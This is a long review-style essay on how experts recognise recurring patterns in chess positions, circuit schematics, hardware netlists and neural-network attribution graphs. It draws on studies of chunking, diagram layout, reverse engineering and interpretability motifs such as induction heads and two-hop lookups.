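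Holding thought this estimate of the number of chunks was far too high. He argued that it would fall by half if one chunk could stand for the same arrangement in white or black, and further if that chunk could also stand for the arrangement anywhere on the board. In *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, Gobet and Simon (1996) point out that the 1973 program already treated identical white and black patterns as one, so the first change would not lower the estimate. They used mirror images to test the claim about location.

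They showed 25 players chess positions for five seconds each. Some positions were normal, some had White's and Black's sides swapped, some were flipped from left to right, and some had both changes. A left-to-right flip keeps all the attacks and defences but moves the pieces to squares where players seldom see them. If chunks recorded only the relations between pieces, the flip should have made no difference.

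| Players | Recall, not flipped left to right | Recall, flipped left to right |
|---|---|---|
| Masters | 77.3% | 62.9% |
| Experts | 49.7% | 38.6% |
| Class A players | 34.5% | 27.5% |

Flipping the positions lowered players' recall by an average of 10.3 percentage points. Recall had fallen by 11.4 points in a simulation that tied every chunk to particular squares. Gobet and Simon conclude that chunks do record location and that the estimate of 50,000 chunks is not excessive. But both the players and the simulation recalled flipped positions far better than random ones, since some patterns appear on both sides of the board. Gobet and Simon also accept that masters have some general concepts, such as the fork, an attack on two pieces at once.

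The simulation gives another reason to treat the figure as rough. Recall rose with the logarithm of the number of chunks, so that

recall = *a* + *b* × log(number of chunks),

where *a* and *b* are constants. By this formula, going from 10,000 chunks to 20,000 improves recall as much as going from 35,000 to 70,000. A small error in measuring a master's recall therefore becomes a large error in the estimated vocabulary. The formula also has an encouraging side for beginners, who gain much more from their first few thousand chunks than a master gains from a few thousand extra.

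Readers of schematics can probably manage with far fewer chunks than chess players. Much of the size of a chess vocabulary comes from location, but a rectifier does the same job wherever it is drawn, and CHREST+ records only how resistors are connected. In an attribution graph, a node's position on the screen also matters less than its connections, so the chess figure of 50,000 is of little use for estimating how many motifs a researcher would have to learn.

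### Eight seconds or ten years

At the usual estimate of eight seconds per chunk, a person could store 50,000 chunks in about 111 hours. But the most common estimate of the time it takes to become an expert is ten years (Gobet and Wood, 1999).

Most of the difference must come from work that the eight seconds don't include. A player has to come across the patterns, remember them for years and learn what to do about each one. Large structures also take longer to learn. Gobet and Simon think that a template may take hours to learn and that masters have several thousand. At two hours each, 3,000 templates would take 6,000 hours, or about 600 hours a year for ten years. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how learning large patterns could fill a decade, even though small ones are learned too quickly to do so.

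At eight seconds each, the 72 chunks in CHREST+ would take less than ten minutes to learn. The participants spent longer than that on their initial training alone. A researcher could probably memorise the shapes of 50 motifs in an afternoon, but would need much longer to learn what each implies and when it is misleading.

### From seven digits to eighty

*Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) tracked how SF, an undergraduate who began with an average memory, developed a memory skill. An experimenter read out random digits at one per second, and SF repeated them in order. After a correct answer, the next list was one digit longer, and after a mistake it was one digit shorter. Over about two years and 250 hours of practice, SF's span grew from seven digits to about 80.

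For the first four days, SF repeated the digits to himself and did about as well as another participant, who soon gave up. On the fourth day he explained that he had reached his limit, but on the fifth his span jumped. SF was a keen long-distance runner, and he had begun to hear groups of digits as running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He later added ages and dates for groups that could not be times, so he remembered 896 as the age of a very old man, 89.6 years. After 100 sessions, he could code 95% of the groups in these ways.

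SF learned quickly because he only needed rules for turning groups of digits into things he already knew about, not thousands of new patterns. His skill was also narrow. His span for random consonants stayed at about seven.

Chunking alone could not have given SF a span of 80 digits. In groups of four, 80 digits make 20 groups, far more than short-term memory can hold. To fit them into seven places, he would have needed chunks of 11 or 12 digits, and there are 100 billion different strings of 11 digits, too many to learn. Chase and Ericsson propose that he also built a retrieval structure, a fixed arrangement in long-term memory that he could attach each group to and later use to recall the groups in order.

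The result sometimes inspires people who want to train expertise, but it comes from a single motivated volunteer. It also depends on the freedom to give material an arbitrary meaning, which readers of diagrams don't have. Thinking of 3492 as a running time can help someone remember it, even though the number was never really a running time. Someone who gave part of an attribution graph an equally arbitrary meaning might remember it perfectly but misunderstand what the network does.

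### Practice in seeing

Most teaching about diagrams relies on explanation, as Kieras's did. In perceptual training, learners instead see many examples in quick succession, decide what each one shows or which diagrams match, and find out immediately whether they were right. The aim is for them to recognise the structure at a glance, without reasoning it out. As late as 2015, most research on helping students connect one kind of diagram with another had tested only explanation.

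Reading offers a simple example of what practice can do. Gobet and Simon mention experiments from the 1970s in which people read text that ran from right to left in reversed letters. They found it very difficult at first, but after many hours of practice they read it about as fast as normal text. They already knew the language and the letters, so practice improved their ability to recognise the reversed text.

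The box-diagram experiment shared some of these features. Participants saw 30 circuits, each followed by the correct diagram, and the later circuits contained patterns from the earlier ones. According to Lane and colleagues, earlier studies by Cheng had found box diagrams more effective than algebra for learning about circuits. But those studies compared two ways of representing a circuit rather than two ways of practising, so they don't show how much the repeated exposure contributed.

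Kieras's students had much less practice of this kind, so their slow start on the target circuits may reflect a lack of practice in spotting the building blocks more than a weakness in the idea of teaching them. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same explanations. One group would then pick out amplifiers and voltage dividers in a few hundred unfamiliar schematics, while the other spent the same time on further explanations. If the first group found the blocks faster but answered questions about the circuits no better than the second, recognition would not have been the main obstacle.

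## When the same system is drawn differently

People who practise on hundreds of schematics also learn the conventions for drawing them. They come to expect the input on the left and the supply at the top, and may recognise an amplifier partly by where its parts are usually drawn. If much of technicians' skill consists of such expectations, they should read a circuit less well when it is drawn differently. The skill would also be harder to apply to graphs of a neural network, which have few settled conventions.

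### One circuit, two drawings

*How To Draw Schematic Diagrams*, an appendix to Horowitz and Hill's electronics textbook (1989), shows the same circuit in an "awful" schematic and a "good" one. The awful version breaks nearly every rule in the appendix and is almost impossible to understand. Horowitz and Hill had seen all of its bad habits in professional drawings.

Some of their rules belong to the formal notation. A heavy dot where wires meet means they connect, so a missing dot can change the circuit. Other rules, such as keeping functional areas distinct and leaving blank space on the page, concern secondary notation and only help the reader.

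The nine-part power supply shows how much layout can matter. In a good drawing, the four diodes of the rectifier form a diamond between the transformer and the capacitor, and the regulator's three parts are grouped on the right. A bad drawing could put the Zener diode beside the rectifier, the transistor at the far left and the resistor at the bottom of the page, with long wires between them. Both drawings have the same netlist, and both supplies would work. But a reader who grouped parts by closeness in the bad drawing would see a group of five diodes, and would have to follow the wires to find the regulator.

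A group can also be hard to recognise even when its parts are close together. Horowitz and Hill warn against drawing a differential amplifier (a circuit that amplifies the difference between two inputs) in an unusual arrangement, because readers will not easily see what it does. Their advice comes from experience, not an experiment, but it suggests that technicians rely on a subcircuit's familiar shape as well as its spacing.

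### What designers use layout for

In 1992, Marian Petre and Thomas Green published interviews with five engineers who had each worked in digital electronic design for over ten years. The engineers demonstrated their computer-aided design tools and discussed how they used them. *Grice for graphics* (Oberlander, 1995) reproduces the main findings.

A schematic shows connections with lines, so the designer can use position to hint at which parts are related. Text has to use closeness to show both, or add cross-references. In a program that adds up a list of numbers, for example, one line sets the total to zero, another adds each number and a third prints the result. These lines do one job together, but other code may separate them.

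The engineers' tools made it easy to search for connections, such as everything wired to a capacitor, but not for functions, such as every filter. Moving a group of parts was also hard work because the designer had to redo the connections. A designer who changes a circuit may therefore leave parts where they no longer belong, and the layout then misleads the next reader.

Petre and Green's interest in layout also came from research on programming. In *Relating cognitive dimensions to expert software development* (2005), Petre recalls that they developed the idea of secondary notation while analysing an experiment with LabVIEW, a graphical programming language. Experts in that experiment used layout and other visual cues that were not formally part of the language.

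Novices make poor use of such cues, according to *Cognitive Questions in Software Visualisation* (Petre, Blackwell and Green, 1998). They tend to lack strategies for searching a diagram, and surface features distract them. They also confuse what is easy to see with what is important, so a badly placed cue can mislead them. Experts are better at telling which layout features reflect the underlying structure, and they ignore the rest. Petre and colleagues cite Petre and Green's *Learning to read graphics* (1993) to support their view that people have to learn to interpret a diagram. Petre's *Why looking isn't always seeing* (1995) compares textual and visual representations of software and concludes that the choice between them matters less than how well a representation supports the conventions experts expect.

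The interviews with five experts show what experienced designers value, but they can't show how experts differ from novices. The claims about novices come largely from research outside electronics, such as work on visual programming. Neither the interviews nor that research measures how much worse a technician would read a schematic with a scrambled layout.

Oberlander explains why a careless layout can mislead readers as well as fail to help them. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners assume speakers have a reason for putting things as they do. Joseph Marks and Ehud Reiter applied this idea to diagrams in 1990 with a program that drew networks automatically. In their example, a diagram of a computer's disk system has one queue with a thicker outline than the others, and the disks are in two clusters. Readers will assume that the queue is special and that the clusters mean something,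 even if the outline and grouping are accidental. They designed the program to avoid such false suggestions.

The same could happen with attribution graphs. Ameisen and colleagues' interface places each feature by token and layer, so features that work together may be far apart, and neighbouring features may have little to do with each other. A reader used to schematics would have to stop treating neighbours as a group, at least until someone rearranges the graph.

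The habit seems to start early. Pule and Attard, in *Spatial cognitive processes involved in electronic circuit interpretation and translation*, asked novice electronics students to turn the schematic of a timer into a plan for assembling it on a board. The plan had to preserve the connections but not the layout, yet the closeness of parts and the paths of wires in the schematic strongly influenced the students' plans. This did little harm because Pule and Attard had deliberately drawn the schematic in functional groups, but the students might have copied a bad layout just as faithfully.

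### Unconventional diagrams in a test

Delahunty, Pérez and Rivera-Reyes (2018), in *Exploring the Role of Spatial Skill in Electrical Circuits Problem Solving*, measured how students coped with unusual drawings. They gave 34 second- and third-year students at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln nine problems on simple circuits. Three problems had a diagram in the usual textbook style, three had a diagram with its elements rearranged, and three had only a description in words.

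The students averaged 96.1% on the conventional diagrams, 79.4% on the unconventional ones and 93.1% on the word problems. If there was no partial credit, those scores correspond to four, 21 and seven mistakes, each out of 102 answers. The same students averaged 98% on questions about principles such as Ohm's law, so ignorance of the basics can't explain the difference.

They did better with no diagram than with an unconventional one. Perhaps someone who reads a description can picture the circuit in a familiar way, while someone given a strange diagram must first disregard its layout. But with only three problems of each type, one or two hard ones could account for much of the difference. Delahunty and colleagues didn't have a second group solve the rearranged problems with conventional diagrams, so they can't separate the effect of the drawing from the difficulty of the question.

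They also gave the students a test of spatial skill, in which people work out the shape that appears when a plane cuts through a solid. Scores on this test correlated at .52 with scores on the unconventional diagrams, but not significantly with scores on the other two types. Delahunty and colleagues suggest that students use spatial skill to form a workable picture of an unfamiliar problem. That is plausible, but scores on the other two types were high and varied little, which makes a correlation with spatial skill harder to detect.

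### Ten students redraw a circuit

A score doesn't show where a reader goes wrong. Ridgway and Cox, in *Investigating Student Approaches to Rearranging Circuit Diagrams*, interviewed ten undergraduates at the University of Nottingham for 15 minutes each while the students redrew a circuit of seven resistors. They had to combine two parts of the circuit, which shared a point, into one diagram with a single ground line.

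Most students looked for a familiar layout, so they started with the left-hand part. It had four resistors, all in parallel, but was easy to misread. One ground line was at the top left, where a supply is conventionally drawn, and most students didn't consider it until later. Some mistook resistors for a potential divider, a standard arrangement in which two resistors in series split a voltage.

Such a mistake can greatly change the answer. Suppose each of the four resistors is 10,000 ohms. In parallel, their combined resistance is 2,500 ohms. A student who sees two parallel pairs, one above the other, and treats them as in series would get 5,000 + 5,000 = 10,000 ohms, four times the correct value.

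Like skilled readers, the students recognised a pattern and used what they knew about it. But they recognised it by its position on the page, which was misleading in this drawing. In another study that Ridgway and Cox cite, trainee science teachers made a similar mistake when they had to connect three resistors in parallel. The symbols were drawn in a horizontal line instead of the arrangement the trainees knew from textbooks, which confused them.

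Ridgway and Cox's students redrew the circuit in one of two ways. Some grouped resistors that looked as if they belonged together and then worked out how to join the groups, which led several of them to overlook the ground connections of two resistors. Others drew a ground line first and attached each part to it according to the part's connections, and they hesitated less than the first group.

This can't show that starting from ground is the better method, because there were only ten students and the more capable ones may have preferred it. The students' main problem, seeing that two labelled points were at the same voltage, also had nothing to do with layout, and some never solved it. Eight of the ten still produced electrically equivalent circuits, each drawn differently.

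Neither the Nebraska study nor the Nottingham one included experienced technicians, so neither tested Geiselman and colleagues' expectation that badly drawn diagrams would reveal differences in skill. Experts might reorganise a strange drawing easily, or they might rely on convention even more than students do. To find out, researchers would have to give experts and students the same circuits in good and bad layouts and compare how much each group's performance dropped with the bad ones.

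### A display that shows what the parts achieve

Good layout only suggests a system's function, but a diagram can also show it directly, as Vicente (1992) did in *Memory recall in a process control system*. His simulated plant used two pumps, six valves and two heaters to keep each of two water reservoirs at a set temperature while supplying enough water.

One display, which Vicente called physical, showed the settings of these parts and the volume, temperature and required outflow of each reservoir, 16 variables in all. The other added 18 functional variables, such as the flow through each valve and the energy entering each reservoir. It drew the water balance as a funnel shape, with the width of the top showing inflow and the width of the bottom showing outflow. If the bottom was wider, the reader could see at once that the reservoir was emptying.

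Twelve engineering graduate students served as experts, and twelve graduate students who had never majored in science or engineering served as novices. They watched the plant for 25 to 30 seconds at a time, then recalled the final value of every variable and said what had happened. Some runs were normal, and some had a fault, such as a leak or a blocked valve. In others, the variables' values came from different runs, so together they broke the laws of physics.

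The experts knew the physics but had never used either display before the experiment, so long familiarity with the drawings can't explain why they remembered more than the novices. On an error scale from 0 to 1, the experts' errors were smaller by .053 on normal runs, .030 on runs with a fault and .017 on scrambled runs. Vicente explains that experts benefit from any rules that hold in the material, provided the rules matter to the task. A fault breaks only one or two of the plant's rules, so an expert can use the others even in a situation they have never seen.

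This is good evidence that expertise can still help when the same system is drawn differently. It is less informative about functional chunks. Neither the experts nor the novices grouped the variables by function when recalling them, and their order mostly followed the answer form, which may have hidden a grouping that would have appeared on a blank page.

The display with functional variables led to better diagnoses overall. It is less clear whether both groups gained from it. The table shows how many people in each group of 12 did better with each display when they had to make increasingly fine distinctions:

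| Distinction and group | Better with functional variables | Better with physical display | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled or not, experts | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Scrambled or not, novices | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Normal, faulty or scrambled, experts | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Normal, faulty or scrambled, novices | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Exact type of event, experts | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Exact type of event, novices | 7 | 4 | 1 |

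When Vicente compared average scores, he found no sign that experts gained more than novices. When he counted people instead, as in the table, the experts gained more on the two finer distinctions (*p* = .021 and *p* = .047). He puts more weight on the counts because the wide variation in novices' scores could have hidden a difference in the averages. But the tests on the counts were one-sided, which makes significance easier to reach, and the second result was only just significant. The experts clearly gained from the functional display, but it is unclear whether the novices did.

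Vicente's two displays also differed in the information they gave. In normal operation, a reader could work out the flows from the valve settings. But when a valve was blocked, the physical display still showed its setting as open, and only the functional display showed that no water was flowing through it. The functional display therefore gave the reader an extra measurement for some faults, and part of its advantage probably came from this rather than from a clearer picture of how the plant works.

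### Functional flow diagrams for students

Vicente's novices had little knowledge of physics to apply to what they saw. Students learning about a system might gain more from a simplified diagram that explains its functions. Richard Satchwell tested this in *Using Functional Flow Diagrams to Enhance Technical Systems Understanding*, with aviation students learning about an aircraft's electrical system. Their training manual contained 39 schematics. For 20 students, Satchwell put a functional flow diagram before each one to show what the system did and how one part affected the next.

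The intended control group used the original manual, but at least six of its 14 members had access to the new diagrams. Some shared rooms with students who had them. Satchwell therefore used ten students from an earlier study in 1991 as the control group, after checking that their test scores and grades were similar.

The students with functional flow diagrams scored higher on questions about what components do, averaging 10.75 points against 8.10. They did no better on questions about the system's structure or behaviour, or on the tests as a whole. The earlier study had instead found an improvement on behaviour but little effect on function. The two studies share a control group, so they don't provide independent support for the diagrams.

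Satchwell then sorted the questions by the skill they required:

| Skill | With functional flow diagrams | Schematics only |
|---|---|---|
| Relating inputs, processes and outputs | 83% | 62% |
| Identifying electronic symbols | 91% | 75% |
| Predicting an outcome | 76% | 63% |
| Tracing a diagram | 74% | 83% |

All four differences were statistically significant. Scores for recalling facts and for identifying relationships were almost the same in both groups. The gain on symbols surprised Satchwell, who had expected students with only schematics to know the symbols better. He had correctly predicted that these students would be better at tracing, because they had to follow the wires repeatedly to understand the system.

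Students also arranged cards into maps of how the systems worked. Satchwell counted the wrong connections made by at least half of each group, and found three among the students with functional flow diagrams and 34 in the control group. This difference may be misleading, because his statistics suggest that only four control students made maps. If so, a mistake counted when two control students made it, but in the other group it took ten. On average, neither group's maps were significantly closer to an expert's than the other's.

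The loss in tracing fits Petre and colleagues' principle that highlighting some kinds of information in any such display tends to obscure others. Satchwell's students also had the schematics, but apparently practised less on them once they had learned what was going on from a simpler diagram. A researcher who learns about a network from a dozen labelled supernodes might likewise get little practice in following the edges underneath, and would need that skill if a label turned out to be wrong.

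## Reading circuits that carry no labels: hardware reverse engineering

Even a badly drawn schematic labels its parts, but hardware reverse engineers have to work out what a chip does from an unlabeled netlist, which they may have recovered by taking the chip apart layer by layer. Some are looking for stolen designs or for hardware Trojans (malicious circuits hidden in a chip), while others want to steal a design.

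Albartus, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020), in *DANA Universal Dataflow Analysis for Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering*, write that such a netlist lacks module boundaries, a module hierarchy and meaningful labels. It also has no layout, and so no secondary notation to suggest which parts belong together. A large modern chip can have millions of parts.

### From gates to a counter

Most parts in a digital chip are gates and flip-flops. A gate computes its output from its current inputs. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and an XOR gate outputs 1 if exactly one of them is. A flip-flop stores one bit and updates it at each clock tick. A register is a group of flip-flops that together hold one number.

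Suppose part of a netlist has three flip-flops, P, Q and R, and four gates:

| Gate | What it computes | Where its output goes |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | NOT P | P |
| w2 | P XOR Q | Q |
| w3 | P AND Q | w4 |
| w4 | w3 XOR R | R |

An analyst could work out what this circuit does as follows:

1. **Trace the inputs.** Start at each flip-flop's input and go back through the gates until you reach other flip-flops. P's next value depends only on P, Q's depends on P and Q, and R's depends on all three. The gates behind an input are called its logic cone.
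2. **Group the flip-flops.** All three have the same clock and feed one another, so they probably form a register.
3. **Work out the behaviour.** If all three start at 0, P changes at every tick, Q at every second tick and R at every fourth.
4. **Find the order of the bits.** With P as the lowest bit, the register runs through 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and starts again. With P as the highest bit, the same circuit would seem to run through 0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7.
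5. **Check and replace.** Confirm that the register adds one in all eight states, then treat the seven parts as a single module, a counter.

An adder has a similar chain of gates to carry a 1 from each bit to the next, but it adds two numbers. Once the analyst has found a few such modules, they can use the connections between them to guess what the larger circuit is for. For example, a counter that triggers something else when it reaches a certain value is probably a timer.

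Speith, Langheinrich and colleagues (2025), in *HAL*, describe a free program that automates much of this. It groups flip-flops into registers, looks for counters and arithmetic circuits, and uses a solver to verify what each one does. The order of the bits is obvious in an adder, so HAL starts there and passes the order on to the registers connected to the adder.

### Grouping by matching and by data flow

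Software can find groups by comparing parts of the netlist with a library of known subcircuits. According to Albartus and colleagues, academic work on reading netlists began in 1999 with advice to human analysts, which included looking for recurring modules and common library structures. Later programs compared a subcircuit's behaviour with that of each component in the library, and could identify small adders, multipliers and counters. Comparing behaviour has an advantage over comparing shapes, because the software that turns a design into gates also rearranges the gates to save space or time, so two identical adders in the design may look different in the netlist.

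The program must select gates before it can compare them, and a large netlist has an enormous number of possible selections. DANA, a program by Albartus and colleagues, avoids this problem by ignoring what the gates do. It replaces them with arrows that show which flip-flops send data to which others, and starts with each flip-flop in its own group. Nine procedures then merge or split the groups, each by a single criterion, such as whether two groups receive data from the same places. DANA applies the procedures in pairs, combines the results by voting, and repeats this until the groups stop changing.

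Albartus and colleagues tested DANA on nine designs, comparing its groups with the names that the designers had given the flip-flops. They used two measures that run from 0 to 1. Purity is the share of flip-flops that belong to the most common true register in their group. It is 1 if every flip-flop stands alone, so they also used normalised mutual information (NMI), which in its usual form is

NMI = 2 *I*(*G*; *R*) / (*H*(*G*) + *H*(*R*)),

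where *G* is the program's grouping, *R* is the true one, *H* measures how finely a grouping divides the flip-flops, and *I* measures how much one grouping reveals about the other.

For most of the designs, both measures were above 0.90. For a circuit that performs DES encryption, the NMI was 0.85 and the purity was 0.49. All the flip-flops in this circuit share the same clock and control signal, so DANA could not use those signals to tell them apart.

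A grouping with a purity of 0.49 can still be useful to an analyst. Suppose a design has 16 registers of equal size and a program joins them in pairs without splitting any. Its purity is 0.5. *H*(*R*) is 4 bits, while *H*(*G*) and *I* are both 3, so the NMI is 6/7, or about 0.86. These scores are almost the same as DANA's, though the actual errors on the DES circuit may have been of a different kind.

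Albartus and colleagues also tried grouping flip-flops by the shape of the logic between them, but this made the results worse. Shape was a poor guide to which bits belonged together, though it might still help in recognising an adder.

Speith and colleagues give an example of how an analyst can use the groups. In a graph of an encryption circuit's registers, the register that holds the secret key should not connect directly to the output. If it does, a Trojan may be leaking the key. The analyst then has to inspect only a few connections at the gate level.

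### Eight students and an expert

Becker, Wiesen and colleagues (2020), in *An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering Technical and Cognitive Processes*, recorded people reverse engineering hardware. Experts are few and mostly work for government agencies or specialised companies, so the researchers trained cyber security students for 14 weeks and selected eight who had averaged over 95% on the training tasks. One expert with five years' experience did the same task for comparison.

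Each person had to remove a watermark from a netlist of 4,653 components. A watermark is a hidden signature that lets a designer prove someone has copied a circuit. They had a paper that described the watermark but had to work out for themselves how to find it. Fifty components were candidates, and 30 of those held the watermark. Nearly 99% of the netlist was irrelevant to the task, so nobody needed to understand the whole circuit.

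The participants could click on components to inspect them or write scripts to search and change the netlist. Becker and colleagues divided the work into three phases:

| Phase | Share of time | Share of scripts run | Share of components inspected by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding candidates | 12% | 15% | 48% |
| Checking which candidates held the watermark | 58% | 55% | 42% |
| Removing the watermark | 30% | 30% | 10% |

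All nine participants went through the phases in this order, which Becker and colleagues take as support for their model. But the task hardly allowed any other order, since nobody could remove the watermark before finding it. The time spent on each phase is more informative. Participants found plausible components fairly quickly, and spent almost five times as long establishing which were the right ones.

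The students took 254 minutes on average (range 169 to 398), and the expert took 162. In *The anatomy of hardware reverse engineering*, Wiesen, Becker and colleagues (2023) describe what seems to be the same group and report that two students were about as fast as the expert. They suggest that success depends on cognitive ability as well as expertise. It is hard to say how much experience helped, because there was only one expert and the students were a select group who had just spent months practising with the same software.

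The fastest student needed 62 scripts and the slowest needed 132, even though the fastest was not a better programmer. Only 47% of the fastest student's scripts were free of syntax errors, compared with 73% of the slowest student's. The fastest student divided the checking into smaller problems, solved one, and adapted the solution to the others. Both students got stuck on how to read data out of the components, the fastest for ten minutes and the slowest for about 70.

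The fastest student also had the highest score for working memory, 126 on a scale where the average is 100. The slowest scored 108. Among the seven students who took the test, those with higher scores tended to finish sooner, but the student with the lowest score was an exception, and the group was too small for statistical analysis. Becker and colleagues suggest that a strong working memory helped the fastest student recall relevant chunks of knowledge. They did not record how anyone mentally grouped the components, so the study can't show whether chunks contributed to the student's speed.

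They also propose defending a chip against reverse engineers by filling it with many structures that look alike, only a few of which matter. Someone searching for the familiar pattern would find too many candidates and have to check them all. A motif that recurred throughout a neural network but did different jobs in different places would have the same effect without anyone intending it.

Better evidence on expertise will require more participants. Becker, Walendy and colleagues (2023), in *REVERSIM*, turned reverse engineering into a game for controlled experiments because experts are hard to recruit.

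### Language models as readers of netlists

In 2026, researchers began to get good results by giving language models the right pieces of a netlist. In *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026) asked models to rewrite netlists as register-transfer-level code, which states how each register changes at each tick. In this code, the three-bit counter becomes a single line that adds one to a number.

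Their system, LOCA, first groups related flip-flops. It then gives the complete logic cone of each group to a separate copy of the model. A checking program tries to prove that each rewritten piece behaves exactly like the original, and LOCA discards any piece that fails. Since a gate-by-gate copy would pass this test, Efe and colleagues also measure how far the code compresses the netlist:

*R* = 1 − (Boolean operators in the code) / (Boolean operators in the netlist).

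The counter's four gates are four such operators, and the line that adds 1 contains none, so *R* is 100%. Efe and colleagues count a recovery as successful if the whole code is proven equivalent and *R* is above 60%.

Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap model, failed in all 13 attempts to recover a 12-bit counter of 110 gates when given the whole netlist at once, but succeeded in all 10 attempts with LOCA. Across 21 combinations of model and circuit, LOCA succeeded at least once on 17, while prompts containing the whole netlist did so on six. The benefit was smaller for stronger models. On five circuits that Efe and colleagues had kept out of development, LOCA raised the success rate from 40% to 80% for Haiku, but only from 72% to 87% for the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5.

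The improvement depended on more than the size of the pieces. Efe and colleagues also tested Sonnet on two circuits that a general graph-dividing program had cut, without regard to function, into pieces about the same size as the grouped cones. None of these attempts succeeded, even with a proof for every piece. With the grouped cones and the same kind of checking, Sonnet succeeded in five of six attempts on one circuit and all three on the other.

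Egan and Schwartz made a similar comparison between functional groups and bogus groups of neighbouring symbols. Efe and colleagues' test is better in one respect, because they imposed the groups on the reader, while Egan and Schwartz had to infer them from the order of recall. But Efe and colleagues used a language model as the reader, and a person might cope better with a badly cut piece or gain less from a good one.

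The models also had some of the weaknesses of human readers. Haiku recovered one audio circuit from the whole netlist in all ten attempts, but succeeded only once in ten after Efe and colleagues changed how the circuit's registers encoded their values without changing what the circuit did. Sonnet recovered a publicly available controller in four of five attempts, but when the researchers altered the controller's behaviour in four places, Sonnet only copied the gates. It had probably recognised the published design and filled in the rest from memory, as a technician might with a power supply.

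Efe and colleagues then tested whether the recovered code was easier to understand. Haiku answered 19 questions about 42 equivalent versions of one circuit. It got 44% right when *R* was below 20%, between 82% and 87% when *R* was 40% or more, and 79% with the original designer's code. So a moderate amount of grouping was enough, at least for this model and this circuit. When editing two other circuits, Haiku made the correct change in all ten attempts with the recovered code and in seven of ten with the netlists. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

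A language model can also direct other programs instead of reading the gates itself. *RTLREX* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this method to recover exact code for all 30 circuits from a 2022 contest, none of which contained flip-flops. For one circuit, the usual programs could not find a formula, so the model constructed one and requested tests where the formula seemed to fail. Two of the inputs contributed 511 to the output when their sum was 511, but −512 when it was 512. The model inferred that the circuit stored the sum as a signed 10-bit number, which can't go above 511, and corrected the code.

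### Designed circuits and trained ones

People who study neural networks start with much the same problem as reverse engineers, because nobody has labelled the features or marked where one computation ends and another begins. Groups may also overlap in both cases. One gate can feed several registers, so LOCA gives each copy of the model its own copy of the gate. A feature in a network can also contribute to several computations, so a method that puts each feature in exactly one group may separate features that belong together.

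But a reverse engineer normally knows what every gate does. HAL can't load a netlist without a library that specifies each gate's function, and interpretability researchers have no such library for features.

Efe and colleagues took a small circuit of 43 gates and gave each type of gate a false label, for example by calling every AND gate an OR gate. Someone who knew how the circuit had been prepared would still have had 379 possible interpretations left after ruling out those that failed random tests. The researchers tried the true interpretation and eight others. Sonnet's code for the true one was the shortest, but only narrowly, and it also wrote compact code for wrong ones. A neat account of a neural network could likewise be wrong if it relies on mistaken labels for the features.

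Flip-flops are another advantage, because they are easy to identify and show where to start grouping. An attribution graph has no obvious equivalent.

Designers also follow conventions that the software can use. DANA gives priority to groups of at least eight flip-flops because data usually moves through large registers, and an analyst who knows that a processor handles 32 bits at a time can set it to look for groups of that size. Training a neural network follows no such conventions, so similar assumptions could produce groups that look sensible but don't exist in the network.

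Finally, reverse engineers can check their work much more thoroughly than interpretability researchers can. Albartus and colleagues could score DANA's groups against the designers' names, and a solver can often prove that a proposed module behaves like the original for every input. No one has a list of the true groups in a language model, and an attribution graph covers only one prompt.

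## Recurring patterns found in neural networks

Reverse engineers can search a netlist for adders and counters because chip designers often reuse them. Interpretability researchers first have to find out whether a language model's graphs contain motifs, and whether each motif has a similar function wherever it appears.

### Early motifs in vision and language models

In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues published *Zoom In*, an essay about InceptionV1, a network that recognises objects in photographs. They borrowed the idea of motifs from biology and thought that studying these recurring patterns might eventually matter more than studying individual circuits.

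One motif is a family of neurons that detect the same feature at different rotations. The vision network InceptionV1, for example, has a set of neurons that detect curves, each at a different angle. The connections into one curve detector are roughly a rotated version of the connections into the next, so a reader who understands one detector nearly understands them all. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in other vision networks too.

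In a union over cases, separate neurons detect different versions of the same thing, and a later neuron responds to any of them. InceptionV1 has one pathway for dog heads that face left and another for dog heads that face right. Both pathways feed into neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way.

The essay's other motif was superposition. A car detector seemed to spread its output over neurons that mainly detected dogs, as if the network were storing the car wherever it had room. Cammarata withdrew this interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Nothing later in the network recovers the car from that combination of neurons. Cammarata never saw another such circuit and knows of no other in print. The motif therefore had only one known example for six years, and that example was probably a mistake.

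There is stronger evidence that induction heads recur across models. The mechanism uses two attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Suppose a text mentions a "Zener diode" and later repeats the word "Zener". The first head has marked each token with the one before it, so "diode" is marked with "Zener". The second head, in a later layer, uses that mark to locate "diode" and makes it more likely as the next word. Anthropic researchers described this mechanism in 2021. A year later, Catherine Olsson and colleagues reported induction heads in models ranging in size from two-layer models to one with 13 billion parameters.

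However, a reader of attribution graphs would have trouble seeing an induction head, because the original graphs can show that information went from "diode" to the second "Zener" but not why.

### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known pattern in attribution graphs is the two-hop lookup, in which a model retrieves one fact and uses it to retrieve another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small production model, completes this with "Austin". It could have memorised the answer, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

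The researchers merged related features into supernodes and found these steps:

1. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features.
2. "Capital" features activate features that promote the name of some capital, which the researchers labelled "say a capital".
3. "Texas" and "say a capital" together activate "say Austin".
4. "Say Austin" raises the probability of the output "Austin".

The graph describes a replacement for the model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the steps in the model itself. They inhibited groups of features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activity, and in one test they also activated features from a different prompt:

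| Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Inhibit "capital" | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | The model gives words that are not capitals |
| Inhibit "Texas" and activate "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

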